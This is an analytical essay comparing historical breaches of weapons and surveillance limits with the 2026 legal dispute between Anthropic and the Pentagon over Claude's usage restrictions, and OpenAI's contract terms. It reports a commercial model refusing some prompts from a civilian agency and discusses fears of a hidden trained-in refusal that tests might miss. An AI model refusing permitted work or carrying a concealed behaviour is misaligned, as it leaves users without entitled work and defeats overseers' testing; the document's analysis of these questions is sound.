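Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later recalled that he and his colleagues had taken for granted that the Americans were cheating too. People who took part in a banned programme have an obvious motive to say this, so it is weak evidence of what drove the decision. Alibek and his colleagues were wrong about the American programme as a whole. But in September 1975, six months after the convention came into force, people in Moscow could read in the newspapers that the CIA had been hiding a toxin. Army scientists had repeatedly destroyed their stocks in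 public to reassure foreign governments, and the three officials who kept the toxin in a freezer undid some of that work.

The limit in the NSA case was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a statute that generally requires the government to obtain an order from a special court before it intercepts communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five departments and agencies, describes how, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush directed the NSA to use its collection capabilities within the country. The agency then collected, among other things, the content of communications into and out of the United States. The programme ran outside the statutory framework from 2001 to 2007, according to Aftergood (2009), *Interim IG Report on Surveillance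 Program Released*.

Federal Times' *Declassified* describes a small group of administration officials who managed the programme and disagreed about its legality. Although the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on Review of the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) found that the department had only a limited role in setting up and running the programme. The administration's lawyers argued that the president's constitutional powers, together with Congress's authorisation of force against al-Qaeda, made the interceptions lawful. James Comey, who became deputy attorney general in 2003, disagreed. The Office of Speaker Pelosi's *IGs Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* quotes his view that the original legal analysis entailed "ignoring an act of Congress". In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify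 the programme. Bush renewed it anyway, and changed parts of it only after Comey and the director of the FBI had prepared to resign.

The New York Times revealed the programme to the public in December 2005, according to *Oversight Fail* by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. In 2008 Congress authorised much of this kind of surveillance, under the court's general supervision, and shielded the telephone companies from lawsuits. It also ordered the inspectors general to investigate. The ACLU complained that their public report revealed very little, and the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) released part of its classified report only after the New York Times sued for it. Most of the intelligence officials the investigators interviewed struggled to name specific successes to which the programme had contributed. Because of the emergency, the president believed that breaking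 the limit would gain a lot, and that belief was enough for him to break it, whether or not it was correct.

### The Japanese navy and the right of supreme command

Warships were hard to hide, so the Japanese navy resisted limits mostly in the open. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Many Japanese naval officers hated the ratio, but the head of the Japanese delegation, Kato Tomosaburo, had the standing to impose it on them because he was an admiral and the navy minister.

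In 1930 the powers met in London to extend the limits to smaller warships. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* records that Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's cabinet sought 70 per cent of the American tonnage, both in these ships overall and in heavy cruisers. It obtained roughly that overall but conceded a ratio of 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* lists Japan's limit for heavy cruisers as 108,400 tons against America's 180,000, and its limit for light cruisers as 100,450 tons against 143,500, which is 70 per cent.

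Kato Hiroharu, the chief of the naval general staff (no relation to the earlier minister), tried to appeal to the emperor to block the treaty. The navy then claimed that the government had infringed the emperor's right of supreme command by signing the treaty over Kato's objections. The constitution gave the emperor command of the forces, and by custom the general staffs advised him on it without going through the cabinet. Kato's side argued that this arrangement also covered the size of the fleet. The government's defenders answered that a separate article covered the size of the forces, on which the cabinet advised the emperor. If the navy's reading had prevailed, no cabinet could have signed an arms treaty without the admirals' consent.

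Hamaguchi prevailed this time, and Japan ratified the treaty in October 1930. The National Diet Library attributes his success to support from the public, senior statesmen and Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the throne. The cabinet also promised the navy extra money to make up for the treaty's restrictions, if finances allowed.

Six weeks later a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and he died of his wounds the following year. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi, who as opposition leader in 1930 had used the supreme command argument against Hamaguchi. Over the next two years the navy's leadership retired most of the senior officers who had supported the treaties. At the end of 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and both treaties stopped binding it at the end of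 1936. Until then it had mostly kept to the agreed tonnages, though several of its cruisers were heavier than it declared. In 1937 it laid down the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built.

Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties was lawful, so it did not override the limits agreed with Britain and the United States. Inside Japan, however, opponents of the treaties had overridden civilian control by killing or removing the people who could refuse them. A change in detection cannot explain why Japan accepted limits in 1930 and rejected them in 1936, because foreign attachés could count ships equally easily in both years. By 1936 the army had conquered Manchuria, people in Tokyo were talking of a national emergency, and opposing the navy had become dangerous for politicians.

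### The cases compared

| Body | Limit | What it did, and who approved | Hidden for | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army | Nixon's orders, 1969–70 | Destroyed its stocks, under written orders | Not hidden | Partly public destruction | Stockpile gone by 1972 |
| CIA | The same orders | Three staff kept a toxin; superiors did not know | 5 years | An officer's tip, 1975 | Senate hearings |
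| German armed forces | Treaty of Versailles, 1919 | Trained and designed weapons abroad; some chancellors approved | About 4 years | Newspaper report, 1926 | Training continued; open rearmament in 1935 |
| Soviet military and Biopreparat | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Built a weapons programme; the leadership approved | 14 years from the convention's entry into force | Defector, 1989 | Admission in 1992; military laboratories still closed |
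| NSA | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 | Intercepted without court orders; the president ordered it | 4 years | Newspaper report, 2005 | Congress authorised much of it in 2008 |
| Japanese navy | Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 | Mostly kept the limits but fought them; the cabinet overruled it in 1930 | Not hidden | Open dispute | Political murders and a purge; Japan left the treaties |

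The four secret breaches each took at least about four years to become public, and each time the decisive information came from a person who talked. Allied inspectors caught violations in Germany, but a newspaper exposed Germany's secret work in the Soviet Union. Unit 8200's alleged breach became public after about three years, which roughly fits the pattern. These delays are long compared with the year and a half that a party could tolerate in the repeated game's numerical example.

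Discovery hurt the offenders less than the theory suggests. The German training and the American surveillance both continued after newspapers reported them, and both eventually became open and gained some form of official acceptance. Exposure did end the CIA's breach immediately, probably because nobody in the agency still wanted the toxin.

Another reason that case fits the theory worst is that Gordon and his colleagues gained almost nothing, faced no emergency and suspected no rival. They kept the toxin because destroying it seemed wasteful and nobody was going to check. When the chance of detection is close to zero, a trivial motive is enough to break a limit. It also matters that the people holding the toxin never received the directive that described it most exactly.

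For AI, the most useful distinction may be between breaches that disobeyed political leaders and breaches that those leaders ordered or tolerated. The clearest case of disobedience here involved half an ounce of poison. Political leaders ordered or tolerated the far larger breaches in the Soviet case, the American surveillance case and, to a large extent, the German case. An officer who obeyed the civilian leadership in those cases helped to break the limit. Civilian control of the military therefore protects a limit fairly well when the civilian leadership wants to keep it, and hardly at all when the leadership no longer wants to keep a promise it made to a foreign government or a legislature. Comey's threat to resign won changes to the surveillance programme but did not end it, and he was a civilian official with legal authority of his own.

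### Breaches that nobody found

All of these cases are known because somebody revealed them or fought over them in public. The table can't include breaches that are still secret, so it can't show how often armed and security bodies break limits or how long breaches usually stay secret. If every hidden breach had a one in ten chance of coming out each year, about a third would still be secret after ten years, and the average time to discovery among the known cases would be too short.

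The CIA's toxin almost went undiscovered. About 15 people had access to the vault over the years, but no one kept a log or inventory, and the responsible officer could not remember how the toxin had got there. Colby told the Church Committee that an investigator who does not ask the right questions has to rely on searching the records. But the CIA had destroyed the records of its drug programme in January 1973, and Colby could not rule out that it had destroyed some papers on the toxin project with them.

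The list is also biased the other way, toward breaches, because historians and journalists have little reason to write about a laboratory that destroyed its stocks on time. The Army's step-by-step account of its compliance is in the public record because senators were investigating the CIA's failure to comply. Quiet compliance may be common, and a list of famous scandals wouldn't show whether it is. The list also leans toward countries with a free press and toward the Soviet Union, whose collapse made former officials freer to talk. Present-day governments without a free press may have breached limits without anyone outside them knowing.

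### How AI differs from ships and pathogens

The naval treaties lasted as long as they did partly because warships are large and slow to build. Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving, so the other powers had time to respond before it could launch new ships. American and Soviet inspectors could later count missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. But a ministry that already holds an AI model can use it in a forbidden way the same day it decides to, so a notice period would give the other side little protection.

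Pathogens and toxins are a closer comparison, since a small amount matters and the same laboratory can do permitted and forbidden work. But a model is easier to keep than a toxin. Gordon was tempted to keep the toxin because it was expensive and there was no future source of it. Model weights are also expensive to produce, but anyone with access can make a working copy at almost no cost. An official ordered to delete a model has the same reason as Gordon to keep a copy, and can hide it more easily. An accident with a pathogen can also expose a secret programme. The deaths at Sverdlovsk alerted the world to one that no inspector had seen, whereas a person whom a model has wrongly picked out for surveillance may never find out.

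The Army's obedience is weak evidence that armed forces would obey limits on AI. Nixon could renounce biological weapons because he had nuclear ones and saw little military use for germs. Armed forces and intelligence services expect to use AI every day for work that nobody wants to forbid, and no other weapon makes it unnecessary.

Among these cases, the NSA's surveillance is the best precedent for military AI, because most limits on military AI also restrict how an organization uses technology it already has. The NSA already had the equipment and used it lawfully against foreign targets. The statute restricted whose communications it could intercept and with whose permission, and breaking it took only an order and a legal opinion, not a new factory or shipyard. Computer systems can keep a record of how people use them, which the CIA's storeroom did not, but at the NSA the officials with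 access to such records were also keeping the surveillance secret.

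## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon, like the NSA in 2001, already had the technology whose use was restricted. The department or its contractors held a working copy of Claude, and only a contract ruled out two uses of it. As far as outsiders know, the department did not breach that contract. Its leaders openly tried to make Anthropic drop the limits, and when the company refused, they turned to powers that only a state has. The attempt is unusually well documented because much of the correspondence and several sworn statements later came out in court.

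### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a supplier in good standing. The Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, and in August the government's central purchasing agency agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches of government. Throughout this period, the terms of the Pentagon's use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The record contains no evidence that anyone in the department treated those terms as a security risk before late February 2026.

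A minor episode in 2025 became important later. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department wanted a clause that allowed it, its contractors and its subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department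 move to another supplier if it wanted one.

In January Amodei published an essay that called for firm limits on how democracies as well as dictatorships use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The same month Hegseth ordered that his "any lawful use" provision be added to all AI contracts, and newspapers quoted him as refusing to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two sides met on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that the model was unsafe or open to tampering. He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February and threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that some uses are "simply outside the bounds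 of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

### The directives of 27 February and the week after

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted a directive telling his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbidding every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to do any business with the company. He also instructed Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

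The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Michael completed on Monday 2 March. According to Lin's order, it contains the government's entire rationale. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that it had demanded a role in approving operations, and that it had grown "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying they were "very close". On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days.

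Michael's email is hard to reconcile with his memorandum. If he believed that Anthropic might sabotage American weapons, a signed contract would not have reassured him. The email makes more sense if officials saw the designation partly as leverage, or as a public punishment that could precede a quiet deal, which is how Lin read it.

Agencies with no military role obeyed within hours. The personnel office blocked Claude, State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the nuclear regulator rejected a request to use the model. In the private sector, one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

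### What the three legal instruments allow

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It mainly lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also use it to allocate scarce materials and services, and to pay to expand production. The Act clearly lets the government go ahead of other customers for a product that a company already sells, but it is much less clear whether the government can demand terms that the company does not offer. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may turn down a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms. The government could have answered that the policy was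 not fixed, because Anthropic had already loosened it for the military. An order to retrain Claude without its refusals would have been even more doubtful, because that would be a new product. No court has considered these questions, because Hegseth did not carry out the threat.

He used two other statutes, both of which let the government exclude a supplier. A company must challenge an exclusion under the newer statute by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*), so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

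| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the threat | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
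| What the government may do | Exclude the supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | Exclude the supplier from an agency's information technology, including what contractors use in their work for the agency |
| Safeguards | Written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, with an explanation to Congress | Similar finding; normally notice to the supplier and a chance to respond first, unless national security is urgent |
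| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful (Judge Lin, 27 August 2026) | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1) |

Neither statute lets a secretary forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with a company, as Hegseth did on 27 February. The government's lawyers conceded this and asked Lin to assume that he had not meant it. She refused, noting that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban without citing it, by giving the next contract to someone else. Such a threat can therefore work even when everyone agrees that it has no legal basis.

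The department also had the milder option of winding down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out.

### How the two courts ruled

Lin suspended the government's measures in March, before deciding the case. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 statute, so Anthropic remained barred from defence work while it waited for a ruling.

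The final rulings are compatible on the meaning of a supply chain risk. Lin held that the 2010 statute concerns covert acts such as hacking, and that a vendor does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the D.C. Circuit's majority, accepted that she could reasonably find no hostile motive, according to National Law Review, but held that the 2018 statute does not require one. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". That definition covers model training and a great deal of ordinary business. National Law Review gives the example of a subscription software company that can cut off a customer who does not pay.

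Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She argued that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. Since "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" describe hostile acts, "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation. In her view, Congress wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk quotes her warning that under the ruling a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes in its case summary that she argued Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the opposite of her position and probably an error.

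Henderson's reading has the advantage of giving effect to the word "maliciously". If any manipulation counts, whatever the motive, Congress had little reason to require malice when a supplier introduces an unwanted function. The majority can reply that Congress had the 2010 statute as a model, yet wrote "any person" instead of that statute's "an adversary".

The courts disagreed more directly about why officials acted. Lin found that they had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in a post, and Michael had written in a memorandum that the growing risk came largely from its conduct in the press. The government also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have spared the company the designation. Katsas found that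 the department removed Anthropic because the company refused the "all lawful uses" term. He noted that the department had tolerated years of the company's advocacy and kept negotiating after Amodei's essays appeared.

Each account fits part of the evidence. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, though press coverage had already made the dispute public. But a department that merely wanted a different supplier did not need to stop other companies from buying Claude for unrelated work. That wider ban was part of Lin's case, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower exclusion, which may explain some of the difference.

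The D.C. Circuit's account, that officials excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, is more worrying for other companies that want to limit military use of their models. If it is right, any supplier that insists on a limit runs the same risk, even if it never criticises officials. If officials were instead punishing Anthropic for criticising them, a quieter company might be able to keep its limits.

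The two courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government labelled it a security risk. She relied partly on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The D.C. Circuit held that a chance to object afterwards was enough for Anthropic because the government needed to act fast, and that the department had notified the company promptly. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to that court that the determination was dated 3 March and that it received the document on 19 March. The six-month phase-out also casts some doubt on the claim of urgency, although replacing software that units rely on takes time.

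Lin also faulted how the department reached its decision. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth told Congress that milder measures were unavailable, but he did not discuss any. The D.C. Circuit, ruling under the 2018 statute, accepted that he could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude.

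The rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. It would have had much of that freedom even if it had lost both cases, because Lin stressed that it may choose another supplier and end its contracts lawfully. But she struck down the ban across the rest of the government and the ban on unrelated business.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that applies to every government contractor. A week later, Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and it was still pending on 20 November.

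### Whether Claude might fail in use

The D.C. Circuit's majority relied heavily on doubts about Claude's reliability. Katsas wrote, as MeriTalk quotes him, that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority pointed out that Claude had already declined tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an operation abroad.

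The evidence before Lin makes this fear seem less justified. The refusals that the government's lawyers cited there happened at the health agency, which was not using the military version. Once a Claude model is delivered, it does not change and Anthropic cannot access it. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. On 17 March Michael stated under oath that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

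The remaining possibility is that Anthropic might train a hidden refusal into its next model and the Pentagon's tests might miss it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, calling the technology "a fundamental black box". No test can rule out a hidden refusal in any supplier's model, so the argument depends on whether Anthropic is especially likely to train one. A company that states its limits openly, and offers to leave if the customer dislikes them, behaves very differently from a saboteur. Still, a developer that has strong moral commitments and already shapes its models' behaviour through training has more of a motive than an indifferent one. The department had some reason to worry, but little evidence. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)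 reports that Henderson, after reading Michael's memorandum, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

Anthropic stressed that AI is unpredictable. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and that he had based his proposals on knowledge of how the models fail. The department can answer that it tests its own weapons, has its own directive on human judgment, and bears the responsibility if something goes wrong. A manufacturer can also warn a customer without restricting how the product is used. But the developer has seen failures that the customer hasn't, and a military under pressure to field a weapon may discount a warning.

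Anthropic objected partly because the models are unreliable, and Amodei's phrase about "today's technology" suggests he accepts that this reason for the limit would lapse once they are good enough. But the company also told the court that giving up its limits would contradict the values it was founded on, an objection that no test result would change. Officials therefore had some grounds for doubting that better models would settle the matter.

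### Whether a company may limit a government

More broadly, the government argues that elected leaders, not a company, should have authority over armed force. A supplier that excludes lawful uses also replaces Congress's limits with its own. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so if they all excluded the same use, the effect would be close to a national policy that no voter had chosen. After the September ruling, Michael wrote that soldiers would sleep better knowing no company would insert its opinions into the chain of command.

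The best reply is that a company does not command anyone by declining to sell something. The Pentagon remained free to do everything the law allows with other tools, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supports the government's side, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that takes on work essential to military missions and then reserves control over lawful uses. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a company may insist on once the armed forces depend on its product.

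That dependence matters because it is not always clear what contract terms cover. Someone has to decide, perhaps in the middle of an operation, whether a particular search of phone records amounts to mass surveillance. Michael's strongest example of this problem was his claim that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to another military software supplier. Lin found that the company did nothing to stop the use and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to it. Even so, a commander who hears of such a question may reasonably wonder whether the supplier will support the next operation.

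With Claude Gov, however, the department decides such questions alone, because Anthropic cannot see the prompts or stop the model. This resolves most of the concern about the chain of command, but it also makes the limit rather weak.

Anthropic justified its surveillance limit by arguing that the law has fallen behind what AI makes possible. The company also feared that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. The natural reply is that Congress should change the law. A company that fills the gap itself is making policy without a mandate, however sensible the policy. A promise to stay within the law also binds the department to any changes Congress later makes to it.

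That reply is persuasive where Congress is likely to act and officials read the existing law fairly. The NSA's programme after 2001, which the administration's own lawyers approved, is a reason to doubt that officials will do so. A supplier's refusal is a crude safeguard in such a case, but it doesn't depend on the government's reading of the law. It works only if other suppliers refuse too, and Anthropic's refusal covered only Americans.

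On balance, the government is right that a company should not take part in military decisions, but Anthropic did little of that. Its two limits were conditions of sale, which the department had accepted for about two years and could avoid by changing suppliers. The government's argument about its authority justifies refusing those conditions, but not trying to cut the company off from unrelated customers for proposing them.

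### Civilian officials and a company

No part of the armed forces disobeyed anyone in this dispute. Trump is the elected commander-in-chief, and Hegseth and Michael are civilian appointees. The court record shows no officer who refused an order, hid information from civilians or set policy alone. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. Hegseth had ordered the service to continue during the phase-out, so this use was not defiance. The court docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and the only brief it lists for the government is Thayer's.

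Theories about coups and disobedient generals therefore explain little here, and it is more useful to treat Hegseth as an agent and Congress as the principal whose statutes he had to follow. Hegseth announced his directive on social media, so detection was certain. The penalty was light, because Lin's rulings undid most of the measures but imposed no personal penalty on the officials, and the department kept its exclusion under the other statute. According to Lin's order, Congress did not ask for more information after it received Hegseth's incomplete explanation. An official who expects such light consequences has reason to try an unlawful threat, because the company may give in before a court rules.

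The attempt to pressure Anthropic into removing its limits failed. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. He still considered the company a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He may have meant its standard commercial terms, since the court record shows that Anthropic had offered the Pentagon a contract with only two exclusions. This is a case of substitution, because the department now has to use other suppliers' models for that work.

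## Contract terms and technical control after a model is delivered

OpenAI, one of the suppliers the Pentagon turned to after its break with Anthropic, has published part of its contract. The two sides began negotiating on a Wednesday and announced a deal that Friday evening, 27 February, a few hours after Hegseth's directive. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also reproduces two paragraphs of the contract and some stronger wording that the parties added on 2 March, after critics had examined the first version.

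OpenAI claimed that this agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The published wording doesn't support this. If the claim is true, it is because OpenAI keeps running its model after delivery, while Anthropic hands its model over.

### What the words forbid

The contract opens with permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the limits come after that.

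| Wording | What it forbids | Who decides in the first instance |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" | Illegal uses only | The department's lawyers |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where a rule "requires human control" | Uses that some law, regulation or department policy already forbids | The department, which writes the policy |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information (28 February) | Monitoring without any constraint | The department's lawyers |
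| Not "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" (2 March) | Deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with bought data | The department's lawyers, and perhaps OpenAI through its filters |
| Laws and policies "as they exist today" (OpenAI's explanation, not the contract) | Uses that only a later, looser rule would allow, if OpenAI is right | Unclear |

The weapons limit depends on a rule outside the contract. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, points out that Congress has apparently passed no law specifically on autonomous weapons. That leaves Directive 3000.09, which the department interprets and can rewrite. The word "independently" narrows the limit further, because a model that picks targets for a human to approve isn't directing weapons independently. The limit on high-stakes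 decisions also depends on outside rules, so a social credit system would breach it only if an existing rule required a human to approve the scores.

The contract also rules out use for domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act "and other applicable law" permit. The 1878 Act restricts the use of federal troops as police. The other applicable law includes the exceptions Congress has made to it, such as the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops against unrest.

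The amendment of 2 March improved the surveillance limit by removing the word "unconstrained", but it also added the word "intentionally". American intelligence law already distinguishes between seeking Americans' communications and collecting them by accident. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an agency that taps an undersea cable to find al-Qaeda messages may keep the data it also collects on millions of Americans, and may later search that data for a particular person. A government lawyer could say that nobody intended to surveil Americans. The limit also covers only "U.S. persons and nationals", roughly citizens and permanent residents, so it does not protect foreign visitors or foreigners living abroad.

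OpenAI says a later change in the law would not loosen the contract's limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. But the published text specifies a dated version of only one rule, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" and the opening permission refers to "applicable law", both without a date. The text also cites statutes with years, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, but those years are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended the statutes many times since.

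Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had intended the contract to refer to the law as it stood at signing. Astral Codex Ten and its expert considered this a highly unusual way to read a contract. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the AI blogger Zvi (2026) found that almost all the legal opinions he had seen disagreed with OpenAI, though he could see a case for its reading of the directive. A court might give weight to what both parties intended, but OpenAI would then need evidence that the department had shared its intention.

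The only remedy OpenAI names for a breach of these terms is terminating the contract. It would first have to discover the breach and be sure that it was not just a disagreement about the meaning of a word. It would then have to give up a customer that had just tried to cut another supplier off from much of its trade. The usual disputes clause in federal procurement contracts requires a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending, and the parties have not said whether OpenAI's contract contains one. Americans whom the department monitored in breach of the contract would probably have no remedy under it, since they are not parties to it.

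### Buying and analysing location data

Phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get such records from a phone company. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys bulk smartphone location data and does not believe it needs a warrant. The NSA confirmed in 2024 that it buys browsing data. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* recounts both admissions and cites a New York Times report that this kind of data was the main obstacle in the last talks with Anthropic. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on material collected under FISA, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on bulk commercial data about Americans. Michael replied publicly that giving up publicly available information would hurt military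 readiness.

A keyword search of such data misses whatever people don't state explicitly. Astral Codex Ten warns that a model could read all of it and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

Suppose a military command buys a year of location records for five million American phones. It asks OpenAI's model which phone owners visited a certain mosque in Tulsa and later travelled to New York. It also asks for a weekly report on a named American activist's movements and a loyalty score for every phone owner, estimated from the places they have visited.

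The wording of 28 February could allow all three requests. The Pentagon considers the purchase lawful, so it counts as a lawful purpose. The restriction on monitoring protects only "private information", and a lawyer can argue that records on open sale are not private. Even if they are, the restriction covers only "unconstrained" monitoring, and requiring analysts to write down a reason for each search is a constraint. The contract does mention directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose, which would make the loyalty scores harder to justify. But that sentence applies only to intelligence activities, and the command could say that it was protecting its bases.

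OpenAI denied that its contract worked this way but did not cite any wording that prevented it. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, said that the agreement did not permit bulk analysis of purchased data and that the department agreed. Mulligan said at first that the Pentagon had no legal authority for domestic surveillance of this kind, which seems to conflict with what the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress. She later conceded that OpenAI could not prevent an agency from buying commercial data sets, but insisted that the contract made a ban on mass domestic surveillance binding.

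The amended wording forbids deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", so the weekly report on the activist now clearly breaches it.

The other two requests are less clear. In comments that Zvi reprints, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, tested the amendment by playing an "evil" Pentagon lawyer. This lawyer would argue that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in FISA, which the contract cites, and covers intercepting communications with a device but not analysing records the government has already bought. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply following a target over time, so they don't cover a single search with no named target. The mosque search, which is close to one of Carson's own examples, would then be allowed. Carson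 was also suspicious of the phrase "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit", where "this limitation prohibits" would have been simpler and probably stronger.

The argument about FISA seems weaker than the one about time. The amendment expressly mentions bought data, so a judge may not accept that the parties privately meant that analysing such data is never surveillance. The argument about time has more support, because a one-off search does differ from tracking in ordinary speech. A single calculation of loyalty scores for five million people has no target and no duration, so it fits Carson's loophole better than the report on the activist does, although most people would consider it far worse. Carson still thought the amendment an improvement if the department carries it out in good faith, because existing law does not restrict this kind of analysis at all.

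The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This excludes the most likely users of purchased data, but not all of them. Senator Ron Wyden said in 2020 that a data broker's lawyers had confirmed sales of phone data to American military customers through defence contractors, and such customers need not be intelligence agencies.

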